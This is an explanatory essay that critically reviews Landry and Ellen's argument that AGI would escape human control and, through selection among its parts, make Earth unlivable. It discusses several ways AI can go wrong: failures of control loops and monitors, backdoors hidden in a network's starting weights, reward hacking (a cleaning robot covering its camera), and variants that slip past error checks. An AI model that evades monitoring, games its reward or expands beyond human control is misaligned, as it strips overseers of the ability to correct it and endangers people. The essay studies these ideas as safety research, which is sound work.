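# Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen's case that AGI must be stopped

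## Who Landry and Ellen are and what they claim

Forrest Landry is a philosopher who argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), once it exists, will eventually make the Earth unlivable for humans, and that no technique can prevent this. Remmelt Ellen, a coordinator of the research programme AI Safety Camp, has restated the argument many times for people who work on AI safety. Landry and Ellen conclude that nobody should build AGI, whereas most work in that field treats the safety of advanced AI as a hard problem that may yet have a solution.

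Landry came to the subject from metaphysics and systems design. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's profile, *Forrest Landry*, mentions projects for the FBI, the US defence research agency DARPA and the Library of Congress, and later work on governance and existential risk with Daniel Schmachtenberger's Consilience Project. His main book, *An Immanent Metaphysics*, is 517 pages long and concerns the relationship between self and reality. Civilization Emerging's web page about the book, also titled *An Immanent Metaphysics*, recommends it for advanced students of philosophy. Landry's writing on AI is based on the same philosophical system, which is one reason few AI researchers have worked through the original.

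Ellen came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. He began organising in it in 2015, co-founded Effective Altruism Netherlands and helped launch the first AI Safety Camp, where volunteer teams work on safety projects. He no longer considers himself part of the community.

By his own account, Ellen disliked Landry's argument when he first read it in draft. He found the prose ambiguous and suspected that Landry's confidence might be reinforcing itself, and the conclusion seemed to leave nothing for anyone to do. Still, some points stayed with him. The acquaintance who had passed on the draft also had doubts, but pressed him to summarise it for LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. About five months after that first reading, Ellen and Landry talked for three hours. Landry expected to prepare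 Ellen to convince others, but Ellen replied that his own job was to find out whether the argument made sense. Some of Landry's answers made sense to him, while others sounded like word salad, and Landry dismissed many of the follow-up questions as tangents.

Ellen was not convinced at first, but he kept checking, decided that Landry's way of defining terms was sensible, and wrote seven summaries. He reports that each one needed a lot of one-to-one explanation before even a few patient readers could follow it. Most people who know the argument now know it through Ellen's versions, so a critic cannot easily tell whether an objection applies to Landry's reasoning or only to Ellen's wording.

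### What they mean by AGI

AGI usually means a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as a human. Landry starts with a similar definition. In a March 2023 podcast interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*, he distinguishes narrow AI, which works within a single domain such as medicine or one factory floor, from general AI, which can take on tasks in many. Ellen's definition differs considerably because it also requires self-sufficiency. He uses AGI to mean learning machinery made of connected parts, built from hard artificial materials, that adjust themselves for results across many domains and need no humans to run, maintain or replace them.

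Ellen counts an economy run entirely by machines as AGI, even if no program in it resembles a brilliant mind. In such an economy, robots mine the quartz, plants refine it into silicon and etch the chips, and other machines assemble the chips into servers and more robots. Software on the servers designs the next generation and schedules the repairs. A chatbot that beat every human expert at every exam would not qualify while people still ran the mines, the chip plants and the power stations. In a second interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 183*, Landry estimates that producing one phone chip takes resources and coordination from six continents, which gives some idea of how far such a chatbot is from a fully automated economy.

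Under this definition, the argument does not directly concern a powerful AI that people still maintain, although Ellen expects companies to gradually create AI that meets the definition as they replace workers with machines. He writes "machinery" rather than "machine" because hardware and code can move, merge and copy themselves in ways that a human body cannot, so he sees no stable boundary between one agent and many. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to picture this machinery as a single superintelligent mind protecting its goals.

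The small group that defends the argument uses the term "AGI" in different ways. Landry spoke to Rutt on the day OpenAI released GPT-4 and was willing to call that model general in the sense that it handled several kinds of input, while Ellen placed it in a fuzzy gap between narrow and general. Roman Yen, who summarised Landry for lay readers in *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI long term safety*, defines AGI as any machine that can expand itself and has "self-agency", meaning no limits on the decisions it makes. A reader named Linda objected that this definition was odd and that nobody has a strong reason to build such an AI. The objection is a good one against Yen's wording but weaker against Ellen's, because companies could assemble a self-maintaining industrial base piece by piece without anyone deciding to remove all limits.

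### Alignment and instrumental convergence

An AI is aligned if its aims and effects stay compatible with what humans want. Landry and Ellen ask only that humans survive, which is a far weaker requirement.

Will Petillo, who had interviewed Ellen for a podcast, explains the usual approach to alignment in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024). Many researchers doubt that people could restrain a much more capable system with guardrails or an off switch, so they try to give it goals that make restraint unnecessary. This can fail if the system learns to pursue a stand-in for the real goal. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt might cover its own camera. Petillo lists four things that have to go well. Developers must know how to instil goals reliably, they must pick goals that they themselves would accept, and those goals must also suit humanity at large. People must also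 use the safe systems, without reckless rivals displacing them with unsafe ones. Landry and Ellen add that a system which starts out safe must remain safe at scale and over the long term, a requirement they think no AGI could meet.

The danger AI safety researchers discuss most often is instrumental convergence. This is the claim that agents with very different goals will pursue the same useful means. An AI that aims to make paperclips and one that aims to cure a disease would both do better with more computers, more money and nobody able to switch them off. The harm would come from the AI planning how to get these things.

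Landry's own mechanism, substrate-needs convergence, does not require AGI to plan. "Substrate" means the physical material a system is made of and runs on. Landry claims that over time the parts of AGI that persist and multiply will be those whose effects happen to create the conditions such parts need, and that these conditions kill humans. Good goals would remove the worry about planning, but Landry and Ellen argue that such goals would not prevent this outcome, because selection acts on the parts whatever goals the whole system began with.

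### Three claims of rising strength

Their mildest claim is that nobody has shown AGI can be safe, and a reader can accept it while rejecting the others. Ellen cites Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who wrote in 2021 that no one had published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem is solvable in principle. Ellen compares alignment researchers to the people who spent centuries designing perpetual motion machines, though he grants that flight and moon rockets once looked impossible too. This claim alone supports his modest proposal that funders who have put tens of millions of dollars into looking for a solution should put a few million into finding out whether one exists.

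The next claim is that no method of control could keep AGI safe, even in principle. Ellen calls AGI "uncontainable", meaning that there is no way to establish a sound statistical guarantee that the chance of it killing all humans stays below some acceptable percentage. This could be true even if AGI never killed everyone, just as a city may survive the century without any guarantee that an earthquake won't level it. Ellen thinks the lack of a guarantee is reason enough never to come near building AGI, on the precautionary principle that one should not risk irreversible harm.

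Landry and Ellen make the still stronger claim that AGI would necessarily end human life, with the probability approaching certainty over the long term. Ellen says "the long term" means infinite time in theory and decades to centuries in practice. A constant yearly risk of one in a million makes extinction almost certain eventually, but it amounts to about 0.05% over 500 years. The claim bears on what anyone should do now only if the practical reading is right.

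Ellen reports that Landry estimates selection among AGI's parts would wipe out life across whole ecosystems in under 500 years. Ellen himself puts the long-term risk of human extinction above 99%. His post *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024) cites polls in which AI experts gave figures of 14 to 30%. Ellen gives qualitative reasons for Landry's number, such as that factories can produce hardware much faster than humans can raise children, but no rate from which one could derive 500 years. His own 99% seems to express how sure he is that the argument is sound.

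### The argument in nine steps

Petillo presents the case as a chain of steps, which makes it easier to see where a critic could dispute it. He writes about artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI able to maintain itself and shape world events, but the steps below use the term "AGI".

1. Every system, AGI included, is limited in how fully it can sense, model, simulate, evaluate and act on the world around it.
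2. Machinery that changes itself, through repair, upgrades or replication, has effects that even AGI cannot foresee.
3. Among those effects will be some new parts that act to grow more than AGI intended.
4. Selection favours such parts over the ones that serve AGI's original goals.
5. Preserving the original goals against that pressure takes more control than any system could have.
6. Parts that serve their own needs most efficiently therefore replace the rest, in growing proportion.
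7. Silicon-based machines and carbon-based life need incompatible physical conditions.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things.
9. AGI therefore expands, and in the long run destroys all biological life as a side effect, whatever goals its makers gave it.

In the discussion under Petillo's post, Ellen and at least one other reader called step 5 the main crux. Step 1 is only the claim that control has limits, which hardly anyone disputes. Step 5 is the claim that the control possible within those limits is not enough for safety, and we can't tell where a limit lies just from knowing that it exists. One commenter pointed out that engineers already run complicated systems with very low failure rates by keeping resources in reserve for backups and catching small errors before they compound. Petillo considered this a rejection of step 5 and agreed that the conclusion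 does not follow if the step is false.

He set out only to show that the argument is plausible, and left any proof of step 5 outside the post. He declined to say whether he believes the conclusion, though he had grown less sceptical as he came to understand it. Ellen helped edit the text for accuracy, so its nine steps are a fair guide to what Landry and Ellen claim. They are a weaker guide to how well the two can support it, because a claim that something "necessarily" follows requires much more than a plausible chain of steps.

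### The texts and interviews

Landry publishes his reasoning as research notes in short, indented lines, often splitting sentences into clauses so that readers can check each one. A critic on LessWrong compared the result to a poem. The best known of the notes, *No People as Pets*, is a dialogue about attempts to keep AGI safe by external means. In it, Landry argues that humans would have nothing to offer AGI in return for sparing them. Yen's summary restates this in ordinary language and adds answers to common questions, such as whether AGI could restore itself from a backup after an error. Linda's larger complaint was that the argument assumes an AI with no built-in concern for people, and so merely restates the alignment problem.

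In his essay "The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?" (2023), Ellen argues that an AI that cares about people would still have to detect and correct its own harmful effects, so any limit on control is also a limit on alignment. The essay defines AGI as self-sufficient machinery and distinguishes the claim that AGI can't be contained from the claim that it would converge on extinction. Ellen says it contains no formal reasoning. Petillo later built a series of posts around his summary, *Substrate Needs Convergence*, for readers used to thinking about AI risk in terms of a single agent's goals. Petillo asks sceptics to write down their objections, read the posts meant to build intuition, and then check whether the objections still hold.

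Landry gave two interviews on The Jim Rutt Show, whose host, a former chairman of the Santa Fe Institute for complexity research, was friendly but unconvinced. In the first, Rutt raises the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's view that AGI would be the last invention humanity needs to make. Landry accepts that AGI could do anything physically possible, and he sees real value in narrow AI. But he denies that AGI would use its abilities on our behalf, so he considers its benefits to humans illusory, except perhaps for a short early period. This view depends on his claim that AGI could not stay aligned; if it could, the benefits would be real. He classes AGI as the worst kind of ecological hazard, one that permanently ends all ecosystems.

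In the second conversation, Landry sorts AI risk into three kinds: a takeover through instrumental convergence, people using AI to gain power over others, and substrate-needs convergence. He says he worries less about a sudden takeover than about a slow displacement over hundreds of years. In his account, machines take over physical work and then intellectual work, human labour loses its economic value, and technology begins to create its own demand for more technology.

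Rutt was not persuaded that this would ruin the planet. He argued that agriculture has done most of the environmental damage so far, and that all the world's chip factories would probably fit into a hundred square miles and its data centres into a thousand. Landry answered that toxic by-products spread beyond the factories. He also extrapolated the past thousand years of growth in energy use and concluded that waste heat would make the Earth's surface hotter than the Sun's in under 400 years. His extrapolation does not support that figure, because energy use would have to grow from today's roughly 20 trillion watts by more than 5% a year for four centuries, many times the average rate of the past millennium.

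Rutt replied that growth that cannot continue will stop, and that people could stop it early by capping energy use at around 4,000 watts per person, about the level of Portugal. Landry agreed that the most effective step is for people to become able to make such choices together. But a cap works only while humans can enforce it, and the harm Landry describes comes after they no longer can.

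## Why they say AGI could not be controlled

Once people can no longer enforce limits on self-sufficient machinery, AGI would have to keep its own effects within the range that humans can survive. Landry and Ellen argue that it couldn't, whatever its goals. They reason that controlling anything requires a loop in which a controller senses the world, models it, predicts what will happen, compares the prediction with a standard, acts to correct any difference, and starts again. In Ellen's view, even an AI with good goals needs this loop.

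In a March 2023 interview on The Jim Rutt Show, Landry argued that failure at any one stage would defeat the attempt to make AI safe, and that every stage fails because of an insurmountable limit, mathematical in some cases and physical in others.

### The control loop

The first problem is incomplete inputs. Sensors sit only in particular places, while the effects of a worldwide industry spread everywhere. Noise blurs the readings, and storing them usually requires compression, which loses detail.

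The model built from those readings is also incomplete, since it has to be simpler than the world that contains it. Ellen cites the law of requisite variety, from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. If different disturbances always lead to different results under the same response, a controller with 10 responses to 100 kinds of disturbance can't reduce the possible results below 10. But that condition often doesn't hold. A thermostat can handle many kinds of weather by switching the heating on and off, because most differences in the weather don't change what it has to do. The law doesn't establish how far AGI's task resembles the thermostat's. Ellen adds that AGI would also have to model code it has not yet learned, from inputs it has not yet received.

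Landry's next limit is that nobody can always predict a system's outputs. In *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Petillo contrasts a gas in a container with three bodies orbiting one another. The gas's pressure is predictable because the movements of its atoms average out, but even a tiny error in measuring the three bodies grows exponentially. He suggests that the world AGI acts on may be more like the three bodies. Even so, people can control things they can't predict far ahead. Someone balancing a broomstick on their palm can't predict where it will be in a minute, but they can keep it up by correcting each tilt while it is small. This works only if they notice the tilt and move fast enough.

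Landry also denies that there is a complete test of whether a predicted outcome is safe. Ellen argues similarly that AGI would have to convert very different effects into common measures and weigh them against each other, which involves disputed value judgements. These disputes matter less if the standard is only human survival. Ellen grants that machines can measure and locally control temperature and pressure, but thinks they would fail to do so for countless other conditions.

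At the last stage, Landry argues that no controller can fully constrain what a system does. Machines act in particular places, but the effects they are meant to correct may have spread much further, and every correction takes time.

Ellen claims that the gaps multiply from stage to stage. If, for example, each of the five stages handles 99% of harmful effects and misses the rest independently of the others, the whole loop handles about 95%. A second loop with independent failures would raise that to about 99.8%, which is why engineers use backups. Ellen's case is stronger if both loops miss the same effects, as they would if they relied on the same faulty model of the world.

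None of these limits measures how much control is possible or how much is necessary. Ellen's further arguments are meant to show that more intelligence can't close the gap between the two.

### Monitoring, delay and the meaning of "error"

Ellen writes that it takes several pieces of code to monitor the effects of one. Those pieces have effects of their own, which need more monitoring, and so on. A more intelligent system also has more parts, and the number of ways they can interact grows faster than the number of parts. Ten parts can form 45 pairs and about a thousand groups, while twenty can form 190 pairs and about a million groups.

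Engineers keep such numbers down by blocking most interactions, for instance by letting programs exchange only certain kinds of message. But Ellen also means the physical side effects of hardware, which a software barrier does not confine. He concludes that machinery cannot detect and correct all of its own side effects. That is probably true, but most of a chip's side effects are just a little heat. To keep people alive, AGI would only need to catch the effects that could build up and kill them, which is a much smaller task, though nobody knows how much smaller.

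Delay is also a problem, because by the time AGI finds a fault in new code, the effects may have spread beyond its reach. Ellen argues that holding code back until it has been checked would not solve this, because the inspector is part of the same machinery, stored code can change physically between inspections, and nobody can learn the full effects of code without running it among the other parts it will work with. Software companies partly get around the last problem by releasing an update to a few machines before the rest. But this helps little against harm that takes decades to appear, which worries Landry more than sudden failure.

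Ellen's best point is that errors are harder to define in more complex systems. In a single bit of computer memory, an error is any change from the value originally stored, so the machine can correct errors by keeping copies. If it stores three, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping, a majority vote gives the wrong answer only about three times in a million. Errors are harder to define in the software on a server, and harder still in a large neural network, and there is no original copy of a healthy economy to compare a damaged one with. Backups have the same weakness. Ellen accepts that they work well in aircraft, where the code is not constantly changing, but doubts that they would work for machinery that keeps rewriting its code and altering its hardware.

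He gives an example from neural networks, where someone who controls a network's supposedly random starting values can plant a hidden fault. Even an inspector with full access to the network then has no feasible way to find a single input that triggers it. This shows how far inspecting a network can fall short, but only a saboteur could hide a fault so well, and accidental faults may be easier to find.

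### Rice's theorem

The mathematical result Landry relies on most in the interview is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program computes, not of how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, every algorithm that checks code for the property will, for at least one program, answer incorrectly or never answer. Formally, let C be a set of partial computable functions (functions that a program can compute, though it may run forever on some inputs). If C is neither empty nor the set of all such functions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the function it computes belongs to C.

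No algorithm can correctly judge the safety of every program. Suppose a perfect safety checker existed. Given any program P, someone could write a new program that runs P and then does something harmful. The new program is harmful only if P finishes, so the checker would reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

Landry explains the theorem using the example of a message from an alien civilisation. People would want to check whether the message is safe before reading it, much as a virus scanner checks an incoming document, but no general method can determine this. Rutt asked whether the theorem also rules out an algorithm that determines whether an AI is aligned with humanity, and Landry agreed that it does.

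The theorem rules out an algorithm that gives the right answer for every possible AI. The alien message example makes the theorem look more decisive than it is, because the message's recipients had no say in how the aliens wrote it. Developers, by contrast, can choose to build only programs they know how to check, though they would then reject some safe ones. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) is limited in the same way. It uses Rice's theorem to show that no procedure can correctly certify, for every candidate system, whether it is an AGI under a formal definition. This leaves open whether someone could certify a particular system.

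Programmers have proved properties of particular programs for decades. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) cites CompCert, a realistic C compiler that has a computer-checked proof of correctness. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* also mentions cryptographic libraries and operating systems. Such proofs are slow to write, even for experts, but Galois reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can complete many complex proof steps on its own.

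Such proofs cover much less than Landry and Ellen are asking about. A programmer might prove that a program never crashes with a memory error, because programmers can state exactly what a memory error is. Nobody has an equally exact definition of leaving the Earth habitable, and even with one, a proof would depend on a model of oceans, soils and factories that might be wrong. AGI in Ellen's sense also keeps learning, so a proof about its present code would stop applying unless the AGI accepted only changes that came with their own proofs.

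A more recent paper, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), argues that no checker for sufficiently expressive systems can be always right, always able to give an answer, and fast enough to use, so a developer has to give up at least one of these. Even when the environment is finite, the worst cases can take an impractical amount of computation. Having one AGI supervise another doesn't help, because the supervisor then needs checking too, much as Ellen argues about monitoring. But the paper also concludes that whether a particular system ever fails in a way its checker misses is an empirical question that no universal theorem can settle in advance. Landry's argument depends on the answer to that question, which Rice's theorem doesn't provide.

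### How yearly risks add up

Ellen argues that AGI's failures would build up at an unknown rate, and that over a long enough period this would push the risk of extinction above 99%. Whether the risk would get that high depends on how it changes over time.

To illustrate with invented numbers, if AGI has a constant 1% chance each year of a failure that kills everyone, the total chance of extinction passes 99% after about 459 years. If instead the risk starts at 1% and shrinks by a tenth each year, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, the yearly risks add up to 10% over infinite time, and the total chance of extinction never exceeds about 9.5%.

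A yearly extinction risk that keeps falling can still add up to certainty if it falls slowly enough. If the risk in year n is 1% divided by n, extinction is eventually certain, but the cumulative probability takes roughly 10^200 years to pass 99%. The argument therefore needs a reason why the yearly risk would not fall fast enough to prevent this. To matter in practice, it also needs the cumulative probability to build up within centuries.

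One commenter on LessWrong argued to Ellen that an AI able to reflect on itself would look for ways to make its own failure less likely, so most of the danger should fall in a fairly short period after it becomes powerful. The commenter added that the AI could split into many independent agents, each with a share of the resources, so that the others could overpower any one that went wrong. The commenter compared this to a democracy, where one person going mad does less damage than a mad dictator. Ellen replied that an essential difference is that the people in a democracy have similar needs. Machines also share needs with each other, but not with humans, so they might all fail to prevent the same harm to us.

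Ellen also argued that AGI can improve its control only so far, because it can't correct effects that it can't track. The commenter looked through Ellen's list of theorems and found that the familiar ones did not seem to limit how reliable a system could become. The commenter added that you can reason about something without simulating it. Ellen thought that AGI could not act to prevent a failure it was unable to simulate. That is too strong, since a fuse protects a house from electrical faults that nobody has simulated. He is right that some failures may remain untrackable, but he gives no argument that they would go on being lethal at a steady rate, as they would have to for the yearly risk not to fall towards zero.

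### Factories, successors and a Boeing door

The AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa raised a more practical objection in a comment on Ellen's October 2024 post about a protest at OpenAI. He pointed out that semiconductor factories are highly automated, yet errors there don't build up until they kill everyone inside, because people and machines notice and correct them.

Ellen answered that factories also depend on people. If a factory kills too many workers, others refuse to work there, and the mines, power stations and builders that supply it depend on workers in the same way. Economic pressure therefore does much to keep factories tolerable for humans, even when nobody has identified a particular danger. AGI would run its own supply chain, so that pressure would disappear and only deliberate control would remain. This is a good reason not to treat today's factories as evidence that AGI would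 be safe. It doesn't show that deliberate control would fail, and Ellen himself went on to ask whether control mechanisms alone would be enough.

Another commenter, replying to Ellen's 2023 essay, expected a well-designed first AI to solve the problem before acting in the world. It would design a successor whose error correction would keep its values intact practically forever, and the successor would take charge of the planet and leave nothing to natural selection. Ellen accused the commenter of treating error correction as magic. He argued that codes that protect stored bits don't detect whether a neural network has learned something harmful, or whether an industry is slowly poisoning its surroundings. He also put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that such a machine would be safe. His reply shows that error-correcting codes are not enough, but a capable AI might find methods nobody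 has thought of yet, and neither Ellen nor the commenter can show whether it would.

A reader of Petillo's summary suggested that an aligned AI would not need to control itself forever. If humans can work out that AGI must eventually turn dangerous, an AI that shared our concerns could work it out too and shut itself down while it still cared. The reply was that the AI might not stay aligned long enough, or might value other goals more. Both are possible, but shutting down takes one decision and is far easier than centuries of successful control, so the limits on the control loop are a weak argument against it.

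In the same discussion, a defender of the argument cited the Boeing 737 MAX that lost a door panel in flight in January 2024, after two fatal crashes had led the company and its regulator to tighten their checks. Small lapses, including missing bolts and a missed inspection, combined to cause a failure that the checks should have prevented. The defender argued that adding checks doesn't help when the people designing them have overlooked something important, and that AGI would face many such things in the future.

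The example shows that people can still miss simple faults even with more oversight. But the aircraft landed safely, and investigators could find the cause and order repairs. Aviation became safe largely because people learned from failures that killed some but left others to fix the problem. Landry and Ellen can answer that nobody would be left to learn from human extinction. How much that matters depends on whether smaller accidents would give enough warning first.

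### Attempts to formalise the argument

Ellen and Landry have tried to turn the argument into mathematics with Anders Sandberg, a researcher known for his work on the long-term future. In *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability* (2024), Ellen invited volunteers to help. He said Landry had already formalised his reasoning in computer programs and precise analytical language, but that no theorem in mathematical notation yet proved AGI uncontainable. Explaining the model to Sandberg had taken eight hours of conversation. Ellen asked applicants not to look for flaws until they understood the model, and promised at least one draft paper by the following April.

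Sandberg proposed representing both AGI and the system that controls it as functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. The functions vary in how many elementary logical operations they require and in their "hashiness", or how thoroughly they mix information. The term comes from hash functions, which scramble data so thoroughly that changing one bit of the input changes the output unpredictably. The mathematical problem is to find when a controller can still steer the AGI function to a desired output.

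If AGI and its surroundings mix information as thoroughly as a hash function, a simpler controller is very unlikely to predict which actions will be lethal, though it may succeed if they mix information only a little. Ellen says the model should work under conservative assumptions about how thoroughly AGI mixes information (its "hashiness") and how hard it is to aim for conditions that humans survive. The model also assumes that the controller is less complex than the machinery it controls. Such a theorem could show how much hashiness makes control impossible, but someone would still have to show that real AGI exceeds that amount. Developers might also be able to build systems that mix information less.

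Kwa read the research proposal and did not expect the paper to be crankery. He predicted a result similar to Rice's theorem or the good regulator theorem (roughly, that the best simple controller of a system must act as a model of it). He thought such a result would be only slightly relevant to AI because its premises would be too strong, and he said the same of the average entry in Yampolskiy's list of impossibility results. Ellen replied that both theorems are useful because they establish at least some limits to control.

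Published work in this area often has the weakness that Kwa described. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, argues that "complete control" is impossible, meaning that people can predict everything an AI does and that it meets every safety requirement. Humans have survived alongside many things they control far less completely. In *Limits to Control* (July 2025), Ellen defines AI as safe if its operations keep the surrounding conditions within a range the environment needs, which is a more relevant standard. A theorem about that standard would matter a great deal but be much harder to prove.

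No such theorem seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The programme of the *Limits to Control Workshop*, held in Kentucky in June 2025, listed a forthcoming paper on control limits by Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Thibaud Veron. It also included a talk by Sandberg on theoretical limits to control, titled "Do any of them actually tell us anything?" In November 2026, the workshop's page still had a placeholder for its results.

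The lack of a paper matters because of an earlier dispute over the word "proof". Kwa reported that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, had read some of the material and concluded that "the entire scientific community would probably consider this writing to be crankery". Kwa had also looked at parts of Landry's work and thought its non-standard use of "proof" counted heavily against it.

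Ellen replied that he had never claimed a mathematical proof, only that Landry had reasoned formally in his own notation. He and Landry had stopped using the word "proof" because it misled people. He thought Christiano had misread a statement of the conclusion and dismissed the whole project on that basis. Ellen compared Landry's notation to the formal verification of software, but in formal verification a computer checks every step against fixed rules of logic, and outsiders have no comparable way to check Landry's reasoning. Neither Christiano's impression nor Sandberg's interest shows whether the argument is sound. One sympathetic commenter on *The Control Problem* found the evolutionary perspective valuable, but less so when presented as a demonstration that the problem is unsolvable.

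### The precautionary argument

Ellen's precautionary argument needs only the lack of a guarantee that AGI would be safe enough. It doesn't require a 99% risk or any tendency towards extinction. We can't test AGI's safety by building it, because if the result were bad, nobody would be left to try again. Ellen adds that there are many more ways to disrupt the society and ecosystems that keep us alive than to support them, so an uncontrolled change is more likely to do harm than good.

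Ellen compares the choice of whether to build AGI to one that engineers face with databases spread over many computers. When the connection between the computers breaks, a database can't both answer every request and keep all its copies consistent, so its designers have to pick the less harmful failure. With AGI, he thinks, we can either give up the benefits of fully autonomous machines or risk all life on Earth.

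Many people could accept this without believing that extinction is nearly certain. They would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and a demand for guarantees can rule out too much, since doing without AGI carries risks too. One reader of Ellen's essay remarked that any plan will have downsides, including a plan not to build AGI. The argument supports a permanent ban if a guarantee is impossible, as Landry and Ellen believe, but if nobody has found one yet, it supports a ban only until somebody does.

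## Why they say AGI would evolve to make Earth unlivable

Landry and Ellen think the effects AGI fails to correct would push steadily towards conditions that kill humans, because of natural selection among AGI's own parts. They call this process substrate-needs convergence. Their case needs it because limits on control alone don't make AGI dangerous, since the uncorrected effects might be harmless or cancel each other out.

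### Selection among the parts

Ellen describes the process in *The convergent dynamic we missed*, an excerpt from his 2023 essay. Chips, cables and motors wear out, so machinery that maintains itself without people has to make replacements and run the mines and factories needed to make them.

The parts also change over time. In *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Petillo lists several ways this could happen. A cosmic ray can flip a bit, the system can learn new code, a factory can assemble hardware a little differently, and an old part can behave in new ways once the parts around it are different.

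Some variants last longer or leave more copies than others. As an invented example, suppose two versions of a program run the pumps in lithium mines. One sends waste water to a treatment plant. The other happens to release it into a river, which leaves more power for mining. Mines with the second program produce more, so factories build more equipment for them and install the same program on it. Eventually most mines use the second program, although neither version has a goal or any information about rivers.

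This evolution requires no planning, unlike instrumental convergence. When a commenter described machines as having an incentive to despoil Earth, Ellen rejected the word "incentive". He said small dinosaurs had no incentive to turn the hair-like growths on their front legs into feathers. When he refers to a part's "needs", he means only the conditions it depends on to exist.

Ellen's main analogy is *Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled parasite that reproduces in cats. When it infects a rat, it changes the rat's brain so that the smell of cat urine attracts the rat instead of frightening it. A cat is then more likely to eat the rat and take in the parasite. The rat is far more capable than the parasite, and Ellen thinks small variants could similarly redirect a highly intelligent AGI.

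He also points out that the analogy fails in one respect, since *Toxoplasma* harms the rat but a variant inside AGI might help the machinery around it to grow. The safety systems that restrain growth for our sake would then be the burden on the machinery. Ellen compares them to a faulty immune system that kills healthy gut bacteria, and he expects selection to remove them. But selection can remove them only if versions without them appear and survive long enough to multiply, and the safety systems are designed to prevent that.

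Petillo uses cancer as an example. The immune system destroys most cells that turn cancerous, but a few resist it and kill the person. He leaves open whether AGI would do better than the immune system because it is intelligent, or worse because it is larger and more complex and its growing parts help the whole system survive.

Ellen adds that error correction favours the variants it can't detect. It removes the harmful variants it recognises, which leaves more room for the rest, much as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria behind.

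### A numerical illustration

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose one part in a million is a variant that leaves 1% more copies per generation than its rivals. After n generations, the ratio of variants to rivals is 0.000001 × 1.01^n. The two are equally common after about 1,390 generations, and about 460 generations later the variant makes up 99% of the parts.

Suppose checks remove 2% of the variants each generation. The ratio then shrinks by about 1% a generation (1.01 × 0.98 = 0.9898), and the variant dies out. Even removing just under 1% per generation would stop the variant from spreading.

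But suppose one in a thousand of the variants has a further difference that hides it from the checks. This hidden group starts at one part in a billion, still gains 1% a generation, and catches up with its rivals after about 2,080 generations. So even with checks that recognise 99.9% of the variants, the takeover takes only about 50% longer than it would without them.

Engineers might stop the hidden version without recognising it. If they reinstalled all the software from a master copy every 1,000 generations, and the hidden version reappeared each time at a frequency of one in a billion, it would never exceed about one in 48,000. Ellen doubts that such backups would work for machinery that keeps learning.

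The calculation also assumes a variant can stay hidden while it spreads. Changes to the air or oceans that are large enough to kill people are easier to notice than small ones, though perhaps not in time. Manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons as safe refrigerants around 1930, and chemists realised only in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. Governments then phased them out. Landry and Ellen could answer that the people who made that decision needed the ozone layer themselves, whereas machines wouldn't need it.

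### Do machines need a different planet?

Ellen argues that this would threaten humans because machines thrive in different conditions than we do, and gives chip-making as his example. He writes that silicon dioxide has to be above 1,400 °C to melt, while chips compute best at extremely low temperatures. The melting point he gives is that of silicon, about 1,414 °C. Silicon dioxide, the main ingredient of most sand, melts at around 1,700 °C. The mistake doesn't affect his argument, since a person would die at either temperature.

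However, a furnace can run hot without heating the whole planet. People already work in the same buildings as molten silicon, and operators usually keep server rooms at about 18 to 27 °C, which is comfortable for humans. In a comment on *The Control Problem*, a reader named Mitchell agreed that a town would be in trouble if an AI replaced it with a giant chip factory, but asked where the promised logical necessity was.

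Ellen replied that Mitchell had picked out only one premise. The argument also rests on the premises that AGI can't control most of its parts' effects, and that some of these effects help those parts persist. On this account, robots could turn Earth into a foundry without deciding to. This explains how unplanned harm could happen, but not why it would have to become lethal everywhere. To show that, Ellen would need to identify conditions that benefit machines across the whole planet and that people can't survive.

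Landry suggests some ways that conditions suited to machines could be harmful to life. On The Jim Rutt Show, he said that life depends on a few elements and mild temperatures, while making machines requires high temperatures and computers run best in cold, sterile conditions. Industry also uses many elements that are poisonous to us, and machines would last longer with less oxygen and water to corrode them.

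Life has changed the atmosphere before in a way that harmed other life. Mitchell compared the argument to the belief that oxygen-breathing life wiped out most of the ecosystem that lived without oxygen. Microbes had released the oxygen as waste. But the change took many millions of years, and organisms that oxygen would kill still live in mud and in our intestines.

Petillo considers whether AGI might similarly leave the last pockets of life alone once they were no longer worth consuming. He thinks anyone who expects this must explain why every part of AGI would stay out of those places indefinitely. One possible explanation is that if colonising a swamp takes more resources than it yields, selection works against machines that try.

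The conflict also depends on what AGI is made of. A commenter on *The convergent dynamic we missed* suggested that AGI could move onto biological hardware. Ellen answered that it would then no longer be artificial, and would lose the abilities that come from standardised parts. He also rejected the commenter's fallback, which was to upload people into computers, because he doesn't think a copy made from a brain scan would be human. When Petillo asked about engineered living creatures that did the work of advanced AI, a defender of the argument accepted that substrate-needs convergence would apply to them only to a limited extent, if at all.

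### The barrier argument

In his older dialogue *No People as Pets*, Landry asks what could keep the machine world and the living world apart. Carbon compounds generally react between −100 and 500 °C, and silicon compounds between 500 and 3,000 °C. Nothing in the living world eats machines, but machines could use the atoms in living things, so the two worlds would need a barrier between them.

Only the machines could maintain the barrier, because they would have stronger materials and more energy. The barrier would also have to last forever without a gap, because a single self-copying machine that got through could multiply on the other side.

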